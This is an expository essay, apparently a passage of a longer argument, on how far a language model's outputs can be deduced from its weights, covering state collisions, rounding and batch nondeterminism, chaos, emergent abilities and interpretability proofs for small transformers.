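A prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of 128,255 takes about 16.97n bits to specify. At n = 3,863, this exceeds the state's 65,536 bits, so there are more prompts than states, and at least two prompts must share one. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, well above this limit. Storing numbers with more bits raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

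| Bits per number | Bits in the last-token state | Prompt length at which some prompts must collide |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 7,725 tokens |
| 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,932 tokens |
| 4 | 16,384 | 966 tokens |

The same count gives a minimum for the information loss. If every prompt of 4,000 tokens is equally likely, the prompt has an entropy of about 67,875 bits and the state has at most 65,536, so the loss is at least 2,300 bits.

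This proof uses only the size of the vocabulary, the number of values in a state and the number of bits per value, so it applies to every model with those dimensions, whatever its weights. However, it doesn't identify any two prompts that have the same state. Almost all sequences of 3,863 tokens are gibberish, and the readable ones might be few enough to all have different states.

The count also does not apply to the full set of states. Each additional token adds 17 bits to the prompt, but it also adds another state with room for 65,536 bits. The program keeps information from the earlier positions in memory because attention will need it for later tokens. Two prompts could therefore have the same last-token state, and so the same scores for the next token, but lead to different text afterwards. The count proves that the last-token state loses information, but the machine may still hold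 that information elsewhere.

### Collisions from rounding

Different prompts can produce nearly identical states long before the model runs out of possible states. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that, if information about position fades with distance, the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This is compatible with injectivity, because states can be close without being equal. But rounding can make them equal once the difference between them falls below the machine's precision.

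Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, a model whose weights Google has published. They asked it to count the digits in a row of ones, then in a row with one more. At about 50 digits, the difference between the model's states for the two rows was already close to the limit of the machine's precision. The states for sequences of varied digits remained distinct at greater lengths. When the model had to copy a long row of ones, a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated. The collision searches on ordinary text and code would have included few prompts as repetitive as these.

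Barbero and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Converging internal states would explain this, but the mistake alone does not prove that two states merged, since a model can give the same answer from different states.

Rounding can erase a count. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Starting from 0 and adding 1 repeatedly gives the right total up to 256. The next total, 257, lies halfway between the two nearest numbers the format can store, 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Every further addition gives 256 again, so a sum of 256 ones and a sum of 300 ones come out the same. Many programs avoid this by keeping running totals in a 32-bit format, where the sum stops increasing only at 16,777,216.

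In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) use this stalling to prove a limit on transformers that calculate with rounded numbers. They consider tasks in which rearranging the input tokens rearranges the outputs in the same way. These transformers can perform all such tasks on short inputs, but cannot perform some of them on long enough inputs.

Rounding can also create distinctions. In exact arithmetic, the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so attention without position information cannot distinguish different orders of the same tokens. With rounding, different orders can produce different totals. Park and colleagues show that an attention layer can use these differences to recover much of the order. A proof about real numbers that information is lost, or that it is preserved, can therefore fail on a computer, so its conclusion needs to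 be checked for the arithmetic the machine uses.

Von Strauss tested the effect of coarser rounding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He ran the model at its normal 16-bit precision, stored the last-token states for a large sample of prompts, and then rounded every number in those states to 8 or 4 bits. He found no two different prompts with identical states at 8 bits, but 1,713 such pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

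These collisions came from how the rounding used the available bits, not from a lack of space. Von Strauss's sample came from 100,000 texts. Seventeen bits are enough to give each text a different number, and a 4-bit state has 16,384 bits. But he spaced the permitted values evenly over a range set by the largest number in each layer. One unusually large number therefore widens the gaps between permitted values, and many different numbers are rounded to the same value. He points out that a more careful choice of range could reduce the distortion.

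Rounding the weights has a different effect from rounding the states. Developers often store weights at 4 or 8 bits to save memory. When Nikolaou and colleagues did this with three models, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances between final states were larger than before. On models with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts they tried. Rounding the weights changes the function slightly, but the program can still calculate its states at higher precision.

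### From the prompt to the emitted text

The text a model generates can preserve more about the prompt than a single token can. But under greedy decoding, where the program always chooses the token with the highest score, each prompt leads to exactly one continuation. Prompts of m tokens can therefore produce at most |V|ᵐ different continuations, so they cannot produce most texts longer than m tokens.

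Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a limit that holds even if the prompt need not consist of real tokens. They allow any m lists of d numbers, where each number lies between −r and r and the model cannot distinguish values within a step of size ε. At most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) such prompts can lead to different outputs. There are |V|ⁿ texts of n tokens, so some are unreachable once

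n > m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln |V|.

Beyond this length, the reachable share of all texts shrinks exponentially.

To test the prediction, they kept the weights of several models fixed and searched for artificial prompts that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. For prompts of one to five lists, the search usually succeeded for texts up to a certain length and failed abruptly beyond it. This length grew almost in proportion to the number of lists. In Pythia-1B, an openly published research model, each additional list added about 137 tokens, according to slides by Meyer and colleagues. The search worked for longer texts when they were passages from books rather than random strings, probably because predictable text takes less information to specify.

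The theory overestimates how fast the critical length grows. According to the abstract, the discrepancy is less than a factor of 10, but in the paper's results for seven models it ranges from 7.8 to 20.4 for the simplest version of the limit and from 4.6 to 10.8 for the most refined. Some of the gap may come from the search, which can miss a suitable prompt even when one exists.

With a further assumption about precision, Meyer and colleagues show that a transformer can produce only finitely many different texts, even from prompts of unlimited length, so some different prompts would have to produce the same text. Such a model could not copy every string, because each string requires a different output. When they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, accuracy stayed near 100 percent for short strings but fell abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. This fits the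 prediction, although a model may also fail to copy a string because its training did not prepare it for that length.

Several prompts can produce the same response, so somebody who sees only the response cannot count on recovering the prompt. *PTP* (2026) describes a second model trained to work backwards from a response to a plausible prompt. One can check that prompt by giving it to the original model and comparing the responses, but even an exact match would not show that the user wrote it.

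None of these losses makes the output harder to deduce. If two prompts of 5,000 tokens share a last-token state, anyone with the weights and either prompt can still calculate that state and the next-token scores by following the machine's rounding rules. One can therefore prove information loss in a system whose weights are all known, as step 5 of the argument requires, but the lost information is about the input.

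## What known weights leave out

In the first step of the argument, the observer knows every weight, and in the second, the observer also knows the input and the rules of the computation. For a toy network, the input and rules fit in a line or two. For a language model on a company's servers, they include a random seed, the order in which a chip adds numbers and the number of other people using the service at the time. Someone who has the weights but lacks one of these may fail to predict the output even though the system has lost no information.

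### What else fixes an output

A file of weights is a list of numbers, and the function a network computes also depends on the program that uses them. Suppose the exclusive-or network keeps its weights, but each middle neuron passes on its total unchanged instead of replacing negative totals with zero. If s is the sum of the two inputs, the output becomes s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, so the input (0, 0) gives 2 instead of 0.

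A language model in everyday use depends on several more things:

| What the weights leave out | What it decides | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and code | Which calculations use the weights | The program |
| Prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer | The first states | The record of the request |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Which token the program picks from the scores | The program's settings and memory |
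| Batch size and hardware | The order of additions, and so the last digits of the scores | The server |
| Replies from tools and users | The rest of the input | The transcript, once the replies exist |

The last row is the only one whose missing items lie outside the machine. If a model can search the web or talk to a user, the weights fix only how it would continue after each possible reply. Predicting the whole exchange would also require a description of the website or the person. Afterwards, the transcript contains the replies, so anyone who also has the other items can recompute every step.

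In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in theory. He attributes the apparent randomness of language models partly to settings developers choose and partly to side effects of rounding and hardware.

### Seeds and sampling settings

The deliberate randomness comes after the forward pass, when the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent at a temperature of 1, and 88 and 12 percent at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the higher-scoring token's probability approaches 100 percent, so "temperature zero" is another name for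 greedy decoding.

The draw uses a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. At a temperature of 1, someone who knows the two scores but not the seed has 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the token. Knowing the seed and the generator's code as well removes that uncertainty. H(Y|X) was positive only because X left out part of the input. A service could take its seeds from electrical noise, which nobody could predict in practice. Once drawn, though, the seed is a number in the computer's memory, so it belongs in the micro-description.

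Fixing the seed does not make a language model's output repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but differences in the arithmetic need a separate fix.

### Why the order of additions matters

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back down. In a 32-bit format, the two orders give the same result for these numbers but can give different results for others.

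When more numbers are added, changing their order can produce more different totals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the same eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produced 102 different totals.

Every forward pass contains a vast number of such sums, and the order in which their terms are added depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches to make better use of the chip, and the routines that multiply matrices divide the work differently depending on the batch size. A routine may split one long sum among several processor cores and combine the partial totals when the batch is small, but give each core whole sums when the batch is large. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on how many other prompts share its batch.

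Given the complete set of requests, the server produces the same outputs again. A user sees only one of those requests, so the effect of the others looks like chance. Yuan and colleagues give an older explanation, that outputs vary because the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the program adds their results as they arrive. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no such operation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same bits every time.

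Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested this on a small Qwen model from Alibaba. They ran each text alone twice, then in a batch of 32, and compared the model's top choice of token at 32,640 positions. The two runs alone agreed at every position. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19 percent, all at positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, including the number of changed choices. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such a match, but a match would be expected if the software adds numbers in the same order at all three sizes.

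The effect of batching can also be absent by coincidence. In one version of the model, 512-token texts gave identical results at every batch size tested, while 256-token texts showed small differences at more than half of all positions. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

### Varying answers at temperature zero

Even a change in 0.19 percent of choices can matter, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

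In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of graphics chip type, number of chips and batch size. The largest differences occurred in models trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In bfloat16, the accuracy of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The test has few problems, so a handful of changed answers can change the score a lot. On a larger set of mathematics problems, accuracy varied by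 about one point, although answer lengths still varied by thousands of tokens.

In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" led by only 0.01 percentage points, 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

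The slowdown can be greater when only a few users need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, so the order of additions is always the same. If a token differs from the recalculated one, the system goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

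Higher precision also helps. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues had measured fell to zero, though small differences remained on other tests. To save memory, they propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead changed the weights by training models to widen the gap between the scores of their top two tokens. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

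The programmers removed the variation without changing the weights, by using batch-invariant routines that keep the order of additions constant. This is strong evidence that the variation came from that order, which the description had left out. Anyone with the code and the batch size can work out the order, so it was always recoverable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load, in which case the outputs would contain traces of the missing item.

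A prediction that fails because nobody recorded the batch size doesn't meet Broad's test for emergence, which assumes complete knowledge of the parts.

Rounding does lose information about the input, as happens when prompts share a state. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of adding 1,230 and 23.4 with only three significant digits, which turns 1,253.4 into 1,250, and comments that "we've destroyed information". That is correct, because nobody can recover 23.4 from 1,250 and 1,230. But the result can still be deduced from the inputs.

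### Small differences and chaos

A rounding difference can also grow within a single forward pass. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that small disturbances in a language model's early layers either grow rapidly or disappear completely. Those below a threshold that depends on the input disappear and leave the output unchanged.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences between its states keep growing, at least on average, until the states are unrelated. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and keeps only the fractional part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes the first digit after the point. If two starting values differ by 10⁻¹⁰, the difference doubles at each step, and after about 33 steps it is as large as the whole range.

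In general, if differences grow by an average factor of e^λ per step, an initial error ε reaches size δ after about

n = ln(δ/ε)/λ

steps. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Better measurements postpone the failure of a prediction, but not by much. In the doubling example, making the first measurement a thousand times more precise gains only ten steps.

Doubling also loses information because each step removes a digit of x. If every x is equally likely, the loss is 1 bit per step. The prediction fails because the observer never knew the later digits, not because of this loss. The removed digits are early ones that the observer already knew.

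Someone who knows the exact state of a chaotic system and the exact rule that updates it can follow the system for as long as they run the calculation. Weather forecasters cannot do this because they measure the air only approximately and at limited points. A computer program's state, however, is a finite number of digits, all of which can be copied. In principle, then, chaos does not prevent someone with a complete description of a running network, including its rounding rules, from predicting its behavior.

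*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies loops that feed a model's output back into it as continuous numbers, without first choosing a token. Some loops are chaotic, and others settle into a repeating cycle. The experiment ran each loop twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the runs into batches, which affects rounding. In 190 of 192 chaotic cases with a small model, the two runs diverged by more than 1 percent, at close to the step predicted from the Lyapunov exponent. In 182 of 192 periodic cases, they stayed within 1 percent for all 1,500 steps because the cycle kept shrinking the rounding difference. Nothing random entered the chaotic loops, but a description that left out the batches was too coarse to predict them.

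### One bit in one starting weight

Training a network can be just as sensitive. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. They then repeated the training with everything fixed except one randomly chosen starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, one network classified 41.27 percent of the test images correctly and the other 30.85 percent.

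Two networks whose starting weights differed by a single bit were both right about 90 percent of the time by the end of training, but not on the same images. Across 100 networks with a one-bit change, pairs disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images on average, nearly the same as the 10.7 percent for pairs that started from entirely different random weights. A small language model gave a similar result.

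Researchers disagree about when training is most sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the effect of a tiny disturbance is strongest in an early chaotic phase and fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation when they trained networks identically for the first 50 of the 500 passes and then let the runs differ. The findings could both be right because the studies use different measures, mostly distances between networks in the first and the spread of their accuracies in the second.

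Havlík cites the one-bit result as evidence that a negligible change in a weight can significantly affect the behaviour of the whole network. This is true of a change made before training, but it does not follow for a finished network, which does not go through 500 rounds of adjustment afterwards. Finished language models remain useful after every weight is rounded to 8 or 4 bits, a far larger change than 10⁻¹⁰. Even if a network is sensitive to small changes, someone who has the file still knows its finished weights.

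### Weights with infinitely many digits

If weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits, knowing them would be much harder. There are only as many finite texts and computer programs as there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than that. Almost every real number therefore has no finite description, so no file could store it as a weight.

A reasoner who had the infinite list of digits for each weight could still deduce a great deal. The operations in a standard forward pass are continuous, so finitely many digits of each weight are enough to compute the scores to any desired accuracy. Choosing the top token could be a problem if the two highest scores were exactly equal. No finite number of digits would prove the tie, since a difference might still appear in later digits.

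Chaos would also matter more. In the doubling example, each step brings one more binary digit to the front, so a description with 1,000 digits supports about 1,000 steps of prediction, and every finite description would eventually fail. The digits it lacked would have been in the state from the start, and the system would not have destroyed them.

Actual weights do not raise this difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fit into about 16 gigabytes and have no digits beyond those in the file. The doubling example also behaves differently on a computer. If the computer stores x with 33 binary digits, x reaches 0 after at most 33 steps, because no digits are left to bring to the front.

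### What the weights retain of their training

Training can destroy information about the past for good, as the smallest possible model shows. It has a single weight w and gives w as its answer to everything. Its error is the average squared difference between w and the training examples, so if m is the average of the examples, the gradient is 2(w − m). A training step of size η changes the weight to

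w − 2η(w − m).

With η = ½, this equals m for any previous value of w. The examples 1 and 3 give a final weight of 2, and so do 0 and 4. Someone who knows only the final weight can't tell which examples the developer used or what the initial weight was.

With smaller steps, the starting point can be recovered in exact arithmetic. At η = 0.05, each step shrinks the distance between w and m by a tenth, so anyone who knows m and the number of steps could calculate the starting point from the final weight. But after 1,000 steps the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. That difference is too small to store in a 32-bit number close to 2, so many starting points end at the same stored weight.

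Larger networks differ in how much they forget. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change at the start hardly affected linear models, which have no middle layer. The changed models all made the same predictions on the test images. Networks with one middle layer ended up noticeably different. The instability that makes such training hard to predict also reduces forgetting, because a one-bit difference at the start leaves a visible difference at the end.

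Some information about the training text must still be lost if the text is long enough. Specifying 8 billion tokens from Llama's vocabulary takes about 136 billion bits, while the model's weights hold about 128 billion. Even with the starting weights and training procedure fixed, some different texts of that length must therefore produce exactly the same weights. Someone who has only the weights can't tell which of those texts the model learned from, though the developers may keep the text and a log of the training. Developers usually train on far more than 8 billion tokens.

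Unlike a missing seed or batch size, this information went into the system and the system destroyed it, as step 5 of the argument requires. Its loss still doesn't make any output harder to deduce. If two training histories end in the same weights, the resulting networks respond identically to every input when the same program runs them in the same way. The weights may no longer contain enough information to determine how a network acquired an ability, even though they are enough, together with the program and the input, to calculate everything the network does with it.

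## Unpredicted abilities and behaviour derived from weights

Large language models have often surprised their developers, most famously with abilities, such as arithmetic, that appeared in large models after smaller ones had failed. These abilities are poor evidence about what can be deduced from known weights, because the people who failed to predict them did not yet have the large model's weights. A better test is to take a trained network and try to derive its behaviour from its weights, as researchers have done for several small networks.

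### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They write that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights.

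Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without a major change of design.

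This definition compares models of different sizes and leaves open whether someone with the larger model's weights could deduce the ability. The reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, begins with a stronger idea, which it attributes to the physicist Philip Anderson, that emergence involves new properties that cannot be predicted even from a precise understanding of a system's microscopic details. It then adopts Wei and colleagues' definition. An ability can easily meet that definition without being emergent in the stronger sense.

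### How the score can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the model's expected score is p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from about 0.11 to 0.60. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.5.

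| Chance that each token is right | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it can easily appear unable to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested performed above chance. When they scored answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size.

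Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the abilities that others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a rule that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the second rule disappeared when the researchers instead used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

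The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even while scores stayed near chance. But they noted that this did not explain why scores jumped or allow anyone to predict the model size at which they would.

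Some jumps in ability persist under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the models' error on their training text fell below a certain threshold.

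*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the models' results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similarly abrupt changes during the training of the Pythia models, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed.

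The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the original examples, but not for every jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Following Krakauer and colleagues, they prefer to look for a simple internal mechanism behind an ability rather than a jump in a score.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Forecasters often estimate how well a planned model will predict text, then use that estimate to predict its score on a test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work that extrapolated text-prediction performance to models trained with about twenty times as much computation. It also cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 tests, in which models that predicted text better almost always scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.95 in magnitude.

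According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. But in practice, abilities that appear suddenly, noisy scores and differences between training methods frequently break this pattern. Further training after the main phase can also change a model's scores a lot while adding little computation.

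*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead tries to predict when an ability will appear during a single training run. It criticises earlier work for proposing warning signs without scoring them as forecasts. Its test includes runs in which the researchers prevented the ability from appearing by removing data or changing the network's design. A warning during one of those runs counts as a false alarm.

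These forecasters have only smaller models or an unfinished version of the model they are predicting, not its final weights. Havlík is also describing the situation before training when he calls it "very difficult and probably impossible" to predict a model's abilities in advance. Step 3 of the argument concerns what someone could deduce from known weights. Forecasts of this kind can neither refute nor confirm it, because fitting a curve to other models is not a derivation from this model's weights.

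The abilities of a future model may still be deducible in principle from the inputs to its training. Someone who knew the training text, the starting weights, the code and the order of every addition could calculate the final weights by carrying out the training. This would also show which of the two clusters a particular seed leads to. But it would take as much computation as training the model, and forecasters want an answer with much less.

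### How a network learned to add on a circle

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied an ability that appeared suddenly in networks whose weights they had. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113. The networks received examples but no rule for adding, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

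The network soon answered all its training examples correctly but still did badly on new pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By examining the trained network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It represents each number n as a point on a circle, (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, for which there are standard formulas such as

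cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is largest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. In the example, 126 and 13 are k full turns apart, so they are the same point on the circle.

A single value of k would not separate neighbouring answers well. With k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer, 14, scores 0.998. With k = 30, the score for 14 is only −0.10. The network combines the scores for a few values of k, so the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

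Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier stages of training. They removed everything except the important values of k to see how well the circular method worked by itself, and removed only those values to see how well the network did without it. Both measures changed gradually before the jump. They identified three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump came during cleanup, when the memorised answers no longer outweighed those from the general method.

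The ability was therefore visibly forming in the weights while the test score barely moved. The two measures could not have predicted the first jump, however, because researchers could define them only after understanding the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure. But it also reports that a theory of grokking as competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

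*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the explanation described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. The paper studies a variant with a modulus of 59, in which the middle layer has to double an angle, from s = w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b).

They found that the layer does this by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at an angle φ set by its weights. Together they approximate

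∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs over a full circle. Up to a factor that is the same for every c, the right-hand side is the score for the answer c.

The accuracy of the approximation depends partly on how evenly the neurons' angles are spaced. Yip and colleagues used the angles and the widths of the rectangles to put an upper bound on the layer's error for all 59², or 3,481, pairs of numbers without testing each pair. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights. It turned a description of what the network seems to be doing into a statement that someone can prove from its weights.

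### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of whole networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Checking every input is already a proof. It gave an average accuracy of 99.92 percent and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

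To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the networks choose an answer. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the rest of the network mostly copies the numbers that receive attention. If the two largest inputs are 21 and 20 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets about 77 percent of the attention.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any weights, a certain calculation on them gives at most the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The result is a guaranteed minimum, so the true accuracy may be much higher.

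The first shortcut uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. A second shortcut groups numbers well below the largest and assumes the most harmful one occurs, which saves more work but weakens the guarantee.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
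|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about 4 million times fewer operations than exhaustive checking, and the third about 67 million times fewer. The networks are the same in every row, so the guarantees are lower because of what the proof leaves out. In one case, Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation, just by using a better method to find the smallest possible value of a sum.

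Each of these networks takes four independent random numbers between 0 and 63, which have 24 bits of entropy, and gives an answer with at most 6 bits. It therefore loses at least 18 bits of information about its input, but one can still prove how often its answer is right.

Proofs can also expose weaknesses in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee.

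Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both papers had overlooked. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, and checking the guarantee was three times as fast as running every pair. The guarantee was lower for the other networks, so the explanation was incomplete or wrong for them.

### Attempts with larger models

The main difficulty with larger models is that small gaps in an explanation add up. If an explanation gets the state after one layer slightly wrong, the next layer may enlarge the error and the explanation may then add another. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) expresses the worst case as

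εₗ ≤ Kεₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two states, and eₗ is the new error. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the limit after 20 layers is about 10,500. The actual error may be tiny, but the proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why the errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a network with one layer. When they simplified several weight matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation that people can understand of why such errors do not build up.

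*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* presents another attempt to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the states at many layers with one shared list of features. The researchers applied it to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful limits on the error within a single layer of neurons, but the limits for the whole model were too loose to guarantee anything.

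In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2 Small chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. To make the model easier to check, he trained it with simpler operations, removed a step that rescales its states, and replaced some of its attention with short programs. He then isolated a circuit with three connections and proved that it chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof also covers every sufficiently small change to the circuit's final state, which nobody could check by running examples one at a time.

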